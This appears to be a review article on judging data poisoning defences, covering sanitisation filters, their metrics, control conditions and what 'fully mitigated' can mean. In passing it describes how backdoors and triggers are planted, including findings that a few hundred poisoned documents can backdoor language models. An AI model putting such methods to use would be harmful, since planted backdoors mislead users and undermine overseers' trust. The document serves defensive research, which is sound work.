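# Defining successful mitigation of poisoning attacks, and how defence strength affects the evidence

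## Data poisoning, data sanitisation and the numbers used to judge them

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine learning system misbehaves. The term also covers planting documents in a collection that a system searches for its answers. The most direct countermeasure is data sanitisation, in which the defender looks for suspicious examples and removes them before the data is used. Researchers judge a sanitisation method by a few rates, including how often the attack still succeeds afterwards and what share of the good data the filter removes. All of these rates can change with the filter's setting, so a claim that a defence stops an attack is harder to check than it sounds.

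Anyone can send an email, so a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail is trained partly on messages from spammers. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2023) describe a firm whose filter sends a supplier's genuine offers to the junk folder. A competitor of the supplier has flooded the firm with junk mail containing the supplier's name, and the filter has come to associate that name with spam. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), attackers made several efforts around 2016 to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails, so that later malicious mail would get through.

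In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured how poisoned training messages affect SpamBayes, an open-source filter that sorts mail into spam, legitimate mail and "unsure". When the attacker supplied 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of the legitimate mail.

### What the attacker wants

That attack raised the error across all inputs. Researchers call this indiscriminate poisoning. They also call it availability poisoning, because an owner will switch off a filter that misfiles a third of the legitimate mail.

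A targeted attack changes a model's output on a few chosen inputs without affecting its general performance. Nelson and colleagues also tested this kind of attack, using the example of a contractor who wants a rival's bid sent to the spam folder. An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the chosen email changed its classification 60% of the time.

Backdoor poisoning relies on a trigger, a pattern that only the attacker knows. As *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) defines the attack, the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and gives those examples a label of the attacker's choosing. The trained model then tends to assign that label to any input carrying the trigger and behaves normally on everything else. The attacker needs access to the training data and also needs access when the model is in use, because someone has to present the trigger.

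The metric that reveals a poisoning attack depends on the attacker's goal. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares an indiscriminate attack with a backdoor on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. Changing 20% of the training labels at random reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression model (a simple linear classifier) from 90.1% to 83.0%. When 20% of the images were instead stamped with a small white square and relabelled as zeros, accuracy was still 89.8%, but the model classified 98.8% of the stamped test digits as zero. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy to the random labels but classified every stamped test digit as zero. Checking only ordinary accuracy would have missed the backdoor in both models.

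### Scoring, cutting and retraining

Sanitisation assumes that poison must look different from clean data to work, so a filter can target the difference. The reasoning is that poison that looks just like clean data should not change the model much. Cinà and colleagues note a weakness in this approach, which is that an attacker can make the changes smaller and harder to spot, although this also makes the attack weaker.

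Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe the usual sanitisation procedure in a form that covers most filters. Let D be the dataset of clean and poisoned examples, where each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label.

1. Fit a scoring rule to D, for instance by computing the average input in each class.
2. Give every example a score s(x, y), where a higher score means a more anomalous example.
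3. For each class y, choose a threshold τ_y so that a fraction p of that class scores at or above it, and discard those examples.
4. Train the model on the rest.

The sanitised set is then

D_san = {(x, y) ∈ D : s(x, y) < τ_y}

The threshold τ and the fraction p describe the same decision. Setting p to 5% puts τ_y at the 95th percentile of the scores in class y; lowering τ_y raises p and makes the filter stronger. With p at 5%, the filter removes 250 examples from a class of 5,000, whether the attacker contributed 250, ten or none. A defender can instead fix τ in advance and let the scores determine p, in which case a clean dataset might lose very little data.

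In step 1, the defender has no clean copy of the data, so the rule for what looks normal is based partly on the poison. A batch of poisoned examples in one class pulls that class's average towards itself, so each of them sits closer to the average than it would if the average came from clean data alone.

Koh and colleagues chose five scoring rules to span the common approaches:

- Distance to the class centre: the score is how far x lies from the average of all examples with the same label.
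- Distance along the line between class centres: the score counts only displacement in the direction that runs from one class average to the other, on the reasoning that this direction matters most for telling the classes apart.
- Training loss: the defender first trains a model on everything, and an example scores high if that model fits it badly.
- Distance from a low-dimensional subspace: the defender finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data, and the score is the length of whatever part of x lies outside them.
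- Distance to nearest neighbours: the score is the distance from x to its k-th closest example in the data, with k set to 5 in their tests.

Koh and colleagues also built attacks that got past a broad range of these filters.

Their models were linear classifiers. For neural networks, filters now often score the internal features a trained network computes from an image instead of the image itself (*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, 2025), and the choice of network matters a good deal. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, using a backdoor attack that changes 3% of the labels and leaves the images unchanged. Their rule scored each image by how many of its nearest neighbours carry a different label. They measured its performance by AUROC, the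 probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The rule reached 0.546 with features from a model trained on the poisoned labels, and 0.967 with features from a public image model that was not trained on those labels.

The rule for choosing which examples to remove also affects the result. SPECTRE is a filter that estimates the spread of each class separately, so its scores are hard to compare across classes. When Dey and Islam pooled the scores and removed the 2,728 highest-scoring examples, 2,372 of them came from outside the class that held nearly all the poison, and the filter caught 23% of the poison. Removing the same number from that class alone caught 80.5%. A published result for SPECTRE therefore means little unless the reader knows how the removals were divided among classes.

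### The numbers

Test error is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets wrong:

test error = |{(x, y) in the test set : f(x) ≠ y}| / |test set|

where f is the trained model and the bars count examples. Clean accuracy is one minus this. For an indiscriminate attack, test error is also the attacker's score.

Targeted and backdoor attacks need a measure of their own, the attack success rate. For a backdoor it is

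attack success rate = |{x in S : f(T(x)) = t}| / |S|

where T adds the trigger, t is the label the attacker wants, and S is a set of test inputs whose true label is something else. Papers fill S differently. Khan and Abusaqer use every test image outside the target class, while Dey and Islam use the 1,000 test images of one source class. A targeted attack may aim at a single image, and then researchers repeat the whole attack many times and report the share of repetitions that worked. Zero is not the natural floor in any of these versions, since a clean-trained control, a model trained in the same way without the poison, will sometimes produce the attacker's label by ordinary error.

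Two further rates describe the filter itself. Filter recall is the number of poisoned examples removed divided by the number present. The false positive rate is the number of clean examples removed divided by the number of clean examples present. With ε for the poison rate, the share of the data that the attacker controls, the fraction removed ties them together:

p = ε × recall + (1 − ε) × false positive rate

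Recall therefore cannot exceed p/ε. A filter that removes 0.5% of a dataset containing 1% poison misses at least half of the poison, however good the scoring rule. Papers define ε slightly differently. Koh and colleagues count poison relative to the clean data, so their 3% is 2.9% of the combined dataset.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) gives real counts for all of these from an experiment with gradient matching, a targeted attack aimed at a single test image. The attack poisons 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (1%) and leaves every label correct. Four filters were tested on 20 poisoned datasets. SAGE, the paper's own filter, compares each training image with 22 that an expert has already checked, 20 of them clean and two poisoned. Deep k-NN removes images whose label disagrees with their neighbours' labels. EPIC drops images that are isolated in the way they influence training.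 Meta-Sift ranks images by how clean they seem, and the bottom 1,000 were discarded. The counts, attack success and accuracy below are averages from the paper; recall, false positive rate and test error are calculated from them.

| Filter | Images removed | Poisons removed (of 500) | Recall | False positive rate | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 95% | 94.9% | 5.1% |
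| SAGE | 896.9 | 480.4 | 96.1% | 0.8% | 5% | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| Deep k-NN | 225.3 | 39.0 | 7.8% | 0.4% | 10% | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 50.6 | 10.1% | 1.9% | 40% | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174.2 | 59.5 | 11.9% | 40.6% | 5% | 87.9% | 12.1% |

SAGE's recall is 480.4/500, or 96.1%. It removed 896.9 − 480.4 = 416.5 of the 49,500 clean images, a false positive rate of 0.8%. Attack success of 5% means the attack worked on one of the 20 datasets.

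EPIC has the same 5%, but it discarded two fifths of the training data and left most of the poison in. For this reason, Han and colleagues require a defence to stop the attack, keep accuracy close to what clean data would have given, and remove few examples. Deleting nearly all the data would easily meet the first requirement. In the same paper, a filter named FLARE cut one backdoor's success rate from 94% to 10% but left a model with 46% clean accuracy.

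Recall is a poor guide to attack success here. Meta-Sift caught slightly more poison than Deep k-NN, but the attack succeeded four times as often against it. Deep k-NN removed fewer than half a percent of the images, yet the model trained on the rest was almost five points less accurate than the undefended one. Removing so little data should not lower accuracy that much. The drop more likely comes from some other difference between the undefended and defended training runs. If so, part of the fall in attack success may also come from that difference rather than from the filter.

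Comparing false positive rates across papers requires checking how each paper defines the term. Han and colleagues use it for the share of removed examples that were clean, which for SAGE in this experiment is 416.5/896.9, or 46%. The same 416.5 images are 0.8% of all the clean data. The first figure measures how likely a removed image is to be clean, and the second measures how much of the clean data the filter removes.

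A filter's recall and false positive rate also apply only to the attack it was tested against. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that trains on a small sample of mail with and without each new message, and rejects the message if including it lowers accuracy. Against their indiscriminate attack, it caught every attack email and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. Against their targeted attack, it could not tell the attack emails from ordinary spam, because the attack was aimed at one future email that was not in the sample.

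### Who knows what

An evaluation of this kind involves an attacker, a defender and an evaluator, who have different information. Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. Knowing the test set can be realistic, because an attacker who wants a particular website misclassified has chosen the test case. NIST calls attacks white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when the attacker has little or none, and grey-box in between. It regards black-box attacks as more practical and white-box attacks as the way to test a defence against the worst case.

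The defender usually sees only the mixed data. In Dey and Islam's setting, the defender has no trusted examples, does not know the trigger or the classes involved, and has no sign that an attack took place. SAGE's defender is slightly better off because it has the 22 checked images.

The evaluator can compute every number in the table because they planted the poison. Recall and false positive rate require a list of which examples are poisoned, and attack success requires the trigger or the target. A defender working on real data can observe only p and, given some trusted test data, clean accuracy. For the other numbers, the defender has to rely on someone else's experiment, which may have used information no defender would have. SPECTRE, for example, uses the number of poisoned examples to decide how many examples to remove.

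Three questions remain. The first is when an attack counts as mitigated. SAGE brought the rate down from 95% to 5%, but those two numbers aren't enough to tell whether the remaining 5% comes from the attack or from ordinary mistakes. The second is how defence strength affects the result, since the same scoring rule with a different p would produce a different row of the table and perhaps reverse the ranking. The third is what an evaluator must report about the settings, and about who knew what, before a defender who has only the mixed data can rely on the result.

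## What "fully mitigated" can mean

Researchers who write that a defence stops an attack may mean any of four things:

1. The filter removed the poisoned examples.
2. Attack success fell below a cut-off, such as 5% or 10%.
3. The defended model matches a clean-trained control.
4. No attack within a stated budget can do more than a proven amount of harm.

One result can meet some of these definitions and not others. SAGE left 5% attack success and about 20 poisoned images in the training set, so it meets a 5% cut-off but not a standard that requires removing all poisoned images.

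### Removing the poison

Full mitigation is hard to dispute when a filter removes every poisoned example and nothing else, because the defender then retrains on exactly the data the attacker never touched. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, estimate how much each training example contributed to a given prediction, then look for predictions that depend on a few unusually influential examples. Their method often found all of the poison without flagging any clean examples. In federated learning, where many participants train one model together and the defender screens participants instead of examples, *FL-CLEANER* (2025) counts a defence as successful only at 100% recall.

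When a filter misses some of the poison, it is hard to tell from its recall how much harm the rest will do. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), a study of voice-command recognition, a filter removed 99.0% of the poisoned recordings and left 54. In the same study, a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to make attack success jump, while accuracy on ordinary recordings stayed at about 94.7%. In the SAGE experiment, by contrast, EPIC left most of the poison in and still stopped nearly every attack.

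### Getting below a cut-off

Full mitigation can mean that attack success falls to a chosen cut-off, regardless of how much of the poison the filter caught. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) call a model repaired when attack success is 5% or less, and they stop any defence once it has reduced clean accuracy by two percentage points. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) sets the cut-off at 20%.

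This works well when the attack's success rate starts near 100% and is near zero on a clean model. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested BadNets, a backdoor attack whose trigger is a small patch on the image. Before any defence, it succeeded on every triggered CIFAR-10 image. Their own repair method reduced the success rate to 3%, compared with 0% for a model with no backdoor.

Whether other results from the same experiments count as successful mitigation depends on the cut-off. Further training on a small set of trusted images, with a penalty on large weights, reduced the same attack's success rate to 13% when the trusted images made up 1% of the training set, and to 8% when they made up 2.5%. The 13% result meets the CLIP-guided standard but not a 10% cut-off, while the 8% result meets a 10% cut-off but not a 5% one.

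Lukas and Kerschbaum justify 5% because it probably prevents an attacker from succeeding in practice. Whether it does depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker has better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, so 5% gives little protection to a content filter that accepts unlimited submissions.

A cut-off also doesn't account for how the model would behave without an attack. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies language models that write by filling in masked words over several passes. With the trigger present, one backdoored model complied with 89% of harmful prompts. Without the trigger, it complied with 18% of the same prompts, which the paper attributes to the model's own compliance and not to the backdoor. A defence that completely removed this backdoor would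 therefore leave a rate of about 18% and fail at cut-offs of both 5% and 10%.

A fixed cut-off can also make an attack look mitigated when it still succeeds far more often than chance. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) studies an attack on a drone swarm that does not use poisoned data. The attack succeeds when the swarm carries out exactly the assignment the attacker wanted, which a random scheduler would do one time in 8,000. With no defence, the attack succeeded 6.6% of the time, which is 528 times the chance rate but would still pass a 10% cut-off.

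### Four conditions

Comparing the defended model with a control avoids both errors. The drone paper defines success with such a comparison. It divides the running cost under attack by the running cost with no attack and no defence, and a ratio of one means full mitigation. For a poisoning defence, the full comparison takes four training runs, which differ only in whether the data contain poison and whether the defence is on. Let A be the attack success rate and Q the clean accuracy in each condition.

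| | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | A_c, Q_c | A_cd, Q_cd |
| Poisoned data | A_p, Q_p | A_pd, Q_pd |

Three quantities follow:

residual effect = A_pd − A_c

clean cost of the defence = Q_c − Q_cd

reduction achieved = A_p − A_pd

Dividing the reduction by A_p − A_c gives the share of the attack's effect that the defence removed.

Suppose an evaluator adds the trigger to 1,000 test images. The undefended model gives the attacker's label to 900 of them and the defended model to 80, so attack success falls from 90% to 8%. If the control also gives that label to 80 images, the residual effect is zero. The attack added 82 percentage points, the defence removed all of them, and the remaining 8% is the rate of ordinary mistakes. If the control gives that label to no images, the residual effect is 8 points. The attack added 90 points, the defence removed 82 of them,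 or 91%, and the remaining 80 errors come from the poison.

The fall from 90% to 8% is the same in both cases. Both pass a 10% cut-off and fail a 5% cut-off, so only the control distinguishes them.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports all four conditions for Enron, a collection of emails that a linear classifier sorts into spam and legitimate mail. The attack is indiscriminate, so it is scored by test error. The attacker adds poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The defence combines two of the filters that Koh and colleagues studied, one based on distance to the class centre and the other on distance along the line between class centres.

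| Test error on Enron | No defence | With the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Poisoned data | 34.8% | 28.8% |

The filters worsened clean performance by only 0.3 points. They removed 6.0 of the 31.9 points of error that the attack had added, or 19%, leaving 25.9 points.

### Which control to use

The residual effect above compares the defended model with a control that had no defence. An evaluator could also apply the defence to the control and compute A_pd − A_cd. On Enron, the choice makes little difference, since this gives 25.6 points instead of 25.9.

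The choice of control matters when the defence itself changes the attack success rate. For example, a filter might discard unusual but genuine examples, so that the model makes more mistakes of every kind, including the one the attacker wants. Attack success might then be 1% for the undefended control, 6% for the defended control, and 6% for the defended model trained on poisoned data. This last model is five points worse than the undefended control but no worse than the defended control, so the filter caused the whole increase and the poison no longer has any effect. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs the comparison with the undefended control, because it measures the combined effect of the attack and the defence, while the comparison with the defended control isolates what the poison still does once the defence is in place.

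Few papers run the defended control, which applies the defence to a clean model. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most do not discuss how the defence affects a clean model. They recommend reporting this effect, and their own experiments include runs with no poison.

Leaderboards measure how much clean accuracy a defence removes from the poisoned model only. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) shows how misleading this figure can be by applying the same defences to a twin, a model trained with the same recipe and random seed but essentially no poison. In its BadNets experiments on CIFAR-10, a defence named SAU lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by 1.39 points and the twin's by 2.70. The poisoned model had started about two points below its twin, so it had less accuracy to lose.

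The training recipe can even change whether a defence appears to help or harm the twin. WaNet is a backdoor attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. Three defences against it, based on fine-tuning or pruning, appeared to improve the twin by 1.84 points on average. Xu and colleagues traced this to the benchmark's learning rate, which was due to drop after 100 passes through the data. Training stopped at 100, so the models came out under-trained and any further training helped them. When the researchers changed only the learning-rate schedule, the same defences made the twin 0.78 points worse. A difference in the training run may also explain why accuracy fell with Deep k-NN in the SAGE experiment. Putting a clean dataset through the same defended run would show whether it does.

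One complication in running a proper control is that it has to be clean. The benchmark that Xu and colleagues used does not accept a poison rate of zero, so they put ten poisoned images among the 50,000 and accepted the model as a control only if attack success stayed below 5%. With the Blended attack, even ten images produced 11–16% attack success, against 2–3% for a model that had never seen the trigger. Using the model trained on those ten images as the control would have hidden a residual effect of about ten percentage points.

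The defended control also needs to include the whole defence, including any decision about whether to act. Neural Cleanse first tests a model for a backdoor and repairs it only if the test is positive, so clean accuracy doesn't change when the test finds nothing. When Xu and colleagues forced the repair on a never-poisoned model, clean accuracy fell by 3.40 points. Filters that always remove a fixed fraction of the data have a milder version of this problem, because they discard more clean examples when there is no poison to remove.

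### Attacks that fail without any defence

If the attack never worked, the results will match the control perfectly, so the evaluator also has to measure A_p, the success of the attack with no defence.

Attacks vary widely in how often they succeed without a defence. Han and colleagues found that Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95–100% of undefended trials and Feature Collision in 15–35%, so a defence that leaves Feature Collision at 15% may have had no effect. The same attack's success can also vary between runs. Xu and colleagues trained 11 models with WaNet poison, changing only the random seed. Eight reached 94–99% attack success, and the other three reached 37%, 64% and 75%. Those three had normal clean accuracy, so only a test with the trigger could show that they had not fully learned the backdoor.

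Without A_p, a comparison across attacks can wrongly suggest which one a defence reduced more. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests on CIFAR-10, with trusted images amounting to 1% of the training set, Neural Cleanse reduced WaNet from 29% to 28% and an attack called A-Blend from 94% to 72%. The final figures alone would make Neural Cleanse look more effective against WaNet, although it reduced A-Blend far more.

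In these examples the attack was weak or the training run unlucky. Suya and colleagues found that the dataset itself can also limit the damage. They ran four of the strongest published indiscriminate attacks against undefended linear classifiers, again with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacks mostly did about the same damage on any one dataset, but the damage differed enormously between datasets. The table gives the worst result for each dataset with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier.

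| Dataset | Task | Error without poison | Increase from poison (points) | Separation ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | tell handwritten 1s from 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 |
| MNIST 6–9 | tell 6s from 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 |
| Adult | predict income from census data | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 |
| MNIST 4–9 | tell 4s from 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 |
| Dogfish | tell photos of dogs from fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 |
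| Enron | detect spam | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 |
| Filtered Enron | Enron without the 3% of emails nearest the boundary | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 |

Accuracy without poison does not predict how much damage poisoning does. Filtered Enron has the lowest error without poison but is harmed most by it, while Adult has the highest and its error barely changes.

Suya and colleagues explain the differences by the geometry of the data. A linear classifier draws a straight boundary between two classes. If the class averages lie far apart relative to the spread of the examples around them, which is what the last column measures, few examples sit near the boundary and shifting it a little misclassifies few of them. The other factor is how far out the attacker may place a poisoned point, since a more extreme point pulls harder on the boundary. They proved that these factors govern the strongest possible attack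 in a simplified case, where each example is a single number and each class follows a bell curve. For general data they proved an upper limit:

test error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε × ℓ(size)

The clean loss is the average training penalty of the unpoisoned classifier on clean data. The size is the width of the region where the attacker may place points, measured along the direction the classifier uses. The function ℓ converts this width into a penalty. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the real datasets is a correlation.

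The limit may also explain why filters sometimes help, since a filter that discards extreme points shrinks the region where an attacker can place poisoned points. On Enron, applying the filters raised the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11.

An evaluator who tested a filter only on MNIST 1–7 would see the error rise from 1.2% to about 3.6% and might credit the filter with keeping the damage small. A filter that removed nothing would produce the same figures. Whether the damage is small is also a matter of judgement. On MNIST 6–9, poisoning adds 2.7 percentage points to the error rate, making it ten times what it was. Suya and colleagues measure the increase in points, as earlier work did, but note that the ratio of the error rates might matter more in security-critical applications.

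### Proving a limit

The MNIST results don't show whether the data resist poisoning or whether nobody has yet found the right attack. Four attacks that do equally badly are only weak evidence of resistance, since they may share a flaw. A certified bound is a proven limit on the harm that any attack within a stated budget can do, so unlike an experiment, it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

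However, certified defences usually change how the model treats every input, and Hammoudeh and Lowd cite cases in which these defences caused up to ten times as many errors on clean data. A model with a guarantee against poisoning may therefore perform worse than the undefended model when there is no attack. The guarantee also applies only up to the poisoning budget it was proved for, so a proof for 1% poison does not cover 2%.

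### A defence that destroys the model

Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that a defender can always remove a backdoor by resetting the model's weights, which also removes everything the model had learned. Suppose a defence leaves a model that gives the same answer to every input, and it is not the answer the attacker wants. Attack success is zero, but the model is useless. The attack can still count as fully mitigated under each of the four definitions.

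Under the removal standard, a defender can reach 100% recall by deleting the whole dataset. *FL-CLEANER* rules this out by also requiring a false positive rate near zero and accuracy close to that of a run with no attack and no defence.

A defence can pass any cut-off on attack success by making the model useless, and this happens in real evaluations. Xu and colleagues required a defended model's accuracy to stay within 20 points of its level before the defence. This rule disqualified 48 runs of a defence called RNP, which had met the 5% cut-off only because RNP had ruined the model's accuracy. On ImageNet, a large and difficult image collection, Abad and colleagues found that only Meta-Sift combined low attack success with high accuracy. The other defences either left the attack working or reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Readers often can't tell whether a published defence worked or ruined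 the model, because only about 48% of the defences from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences were reported with accuracy on clean data.

Comparing a defended model with a control shows whether the defence has made the model useless only if the comparison includes clean accuracy and the control is undefended. If the control goes through the same defence, the defence can ruin both models, which then match on every measure. ABL, a defence that tries to make a model unlearn suspicious examples, ruined 41 of the 50 never-poisoned twin models that Xu and colleagues tested it on.

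Even a proof that poisoning has little effect on a model may not show that a defence succeeded. A model that ignores its training data cannot change when someone poisons the data, so a bound on the change that poisoning causes would be zero. A bound on total test error would be high, because the model gives every input the same answer and is wrong on most of them.

A system that answers questions from a document collection can reduce the attack success rate to zero by refusing to answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the refusal rate, the accuracy over all questions and the loss of accuracy on clean data alongside the attack success rate.

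### A working definition

A usable definition has to combine the control, the clean cost and the scope of the claim. A defence fully mitigates a stated class of attacks if the attacks work without it (A_p is well above A_c) and, for each attack in the class,

|A_pd − A_c| ≤ δ

Q_c − Q_cd ≤ κ and Q_c − Q_pd ≤ κ

where δ is the tolerance on attack success and κ is the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy. The evaluator fixes both before seeing any results. Otherwise someone who finds 8% attack success can always decide afterwards that 10% was the standard.

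The control is undefended, so any damage the defence causes counts against the defence. The difference is taken as an absolute value because a rate far below the control's is also a warning sign. The model may be refusing, or failing, on inputs it used to handle. The accuracy condition applies to both defended models because some defences, like Neural Cleanse, act only when they detect signs of poisoning. Such a defence could leave clean models unchanged but greatly reduce the accuracy of poisoned ones.

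Equivalence is a stronger claim than finding no difference. Twenty trials cannot reliably distinguish a 5% success rate from 0%, so the whole confidence interval for the residual effect must fall within the tolerance.

The class of attacks depends on the type of attack, the poison rate and what the attacker knows. An experiment can support the claim that a defence mitigates gradient matching at 1% poison on CIFAR-10. The claim that it mitigates data poisoning in general would need a proof, or at least a serious attempt to design attacks that get around the defence.

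The right values of δ and κ depend on what the model is for. Lukas and Kerschbaum allow a loss of two points of accuracy, while Xu and colleagues allow 20 points, only to screen out badly damaged models. With δ at 2 points, the drop from 90% to 8% is within tolerance if the control is at 8%, but not if it is at 0%. Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair of BadNets left attack success at 3% against a control at 0%, which is within a tolerance of 5 points but not 2.

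## How much poison a filter may leave behind

The definition of full mitigation above sets no minimum for filter recall. Recall is a percentage, and a model trains on whatever poisoned examples are left, so a high recall can still leave enough of them for the attack to work. In a dataset of N examples with a poison rate of ε,

poisoned examples left = N × ε × (1 − recall)

The poison rate after filtering also depends on how much clean data the filter discards:

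poison rate after filtering = ε × (1 − recall) / [ε × (1 − recall) + (1 − ε) × (1 − false positive rate)]

For 100,000 examples of which 1,000 are poisoned, ε is 1% and the formulas give these results:

| Recall | Poisoned examples left | Poison rate if no clean data is lost | Poison rate if 5% of clean data is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.101% | 0.106% |
| 95% | 50 | 0.050% | 0.053% |
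| 99% | 10 | 0.010% | 0.011% |

Raising a filter's recall from 90% to 99% cuts the remaining poison to a tenth. If the attacker had planted 100,000 poisoned examples, 99% recall would still leave 1,000. Discarding clean data raises the poisoned share of the dataset without changing the number of poisoned examples left. A filter that removes a larger fraction of the clean data than of the poison leaves the dataset with a higher proportion of poison than before.

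### A few dozen recordings

Whether ten or a hundred leftover examples matter depends on the attack and the model. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), the voice-command study mentioned earlier, measured this. The researchers used 85,511 one-second recordings in twelve classes: ten command words such as "left" and "stop", one class for silence and background noise, and one for all other words. They added a quiet clap to about 10% of the recordings of other words and relabelled them "left", which poisoned 5,407 recordings, or 6.3% of the training data. The model trained on this data classified 407 of the 408 test recordings of other words with the clap (99.75%) as "left".

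To find out how much poison the model could tolerate, the researchers used an oracle filter, which knows exactly which recordings are poisoned. It removed all but a chosen number of the poisoned recordings and kept all the clean data. They left one poisoned recording, then two, then four, and kept doubling, training a new model each time. This test is the source of the earlier finding that a few dozen poisoned recordings are enough for attack success to rise sharply while accuracy barely changes.

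Thebaud and colleagues also repeated the filtering ten times at 99.0% recall, which leaves 54 poisoned recordings. Across these runs, the standard deviation was 5.8 percentage points for attack success and 0.57 points for accuracy. They call this relatively stable, but the spread in attack success is wide for anyone working with a tolerance of two or five points, because a single run could land well above or below the average.

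Their own filter has to work without the list of poisoned recordings. It learns to represent each recording without using the labels, which the attacker may have changed, and sorts the recordings into 1,000 clusters. It then discards any recording whose label differs from the most common label in its cluster. An optional second pass uses the surviving labels to separate the classes better and clusters everything again. Another option, which assumes that the attacker targeted only one class, removes recordings only from the class that looks most suspicious. The table compares these versions with two older filters. The numbers of poisoned recordings left are calculated from the percentages.

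| Filter | Poison removed | Poisoned recordings left | Clean data lost | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5,407 | 0% | 99.75% | 86.9% |
| Activation clustering | 4.2% | about 5,180 | 24.4% | 99.26% | 85.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.3% | about 1,610 | 43.3% | 99.51% | 70.8% |
| Clustering, one pass | 99.57% | 23 | 7.4% | 1.72% | 93.6% |
| Clustering, two passes | 99.72% | 15 | 5.5% | 0.25% | 91.4% |
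| Two passes, one class only | 99.72% | 15 | 0.26% | 5.15% | 94.9% |
| Oracle, all poison removed | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.25% | 94.9% |

Accuracy here covers a test set in which about one recording in twelve carries the clap, so a successful attack lowers it.

Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned recordings but did not stop the attack, because the roughly 1,600 it left were far more than the attack needed. Activation clustering raised the poison rate from 6.3% to 7.9%, because it discarded a quarter of the clean recordings and almost none of the poisoned ones.

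The two-pass filter matched the oracle's attack success of one recording in 408, but it lowered accuracy by about three and a half points. Restricting removals to one class recovered the accuracy and kept recall at 99.72%, but attack success rose to 21 recordings in 408. The extra clean data the wider filter removed may explain some of the difference in attack success. Chance may explain it too, since the gap of 4.9 points is smaller than the standard deviation across the ten filterings.

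Results for other attacks show even more clearly how poorly recall predicts attack success. When the attacker relabelled the recordings as "on" instead of "left", the two-pass filter's recall was slightly higher, at 99.80%, but the attack succeeded 7.6% of the time. With a whistle as the trigger, recall was 99.82% and attack success was 1.2%. With music playing through the whole recording, recall was 98.6%, which left about 75 poisoned recordings, and attack success was 20.8%. With a dog's bark, recall was 97.6% and attack success was 22.1%. With a louder clap, the filter caught only 0.02% of the poison, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time.

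### Number or share

Adding clean examples to a dataset helps protect against an attack that needs a fixed share of the data to be poisoned, but not against one that needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples. Researchers have found evidence for both kinds, using different attacks.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scaled the training text with model size, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They scored the attack by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of 50 as success.

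The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. In a second experiment, the researchers used a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more of them when they were packed densely into training batches, perhaps because the model then made fewer separate updates on poisoned data.

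Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave the German backdoor a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The curve they fitted to these results implies that the number needed for 80% success grows by only about a sixth when the dataset becomes a hundred times larger. They caution that other curves would fit the same range.

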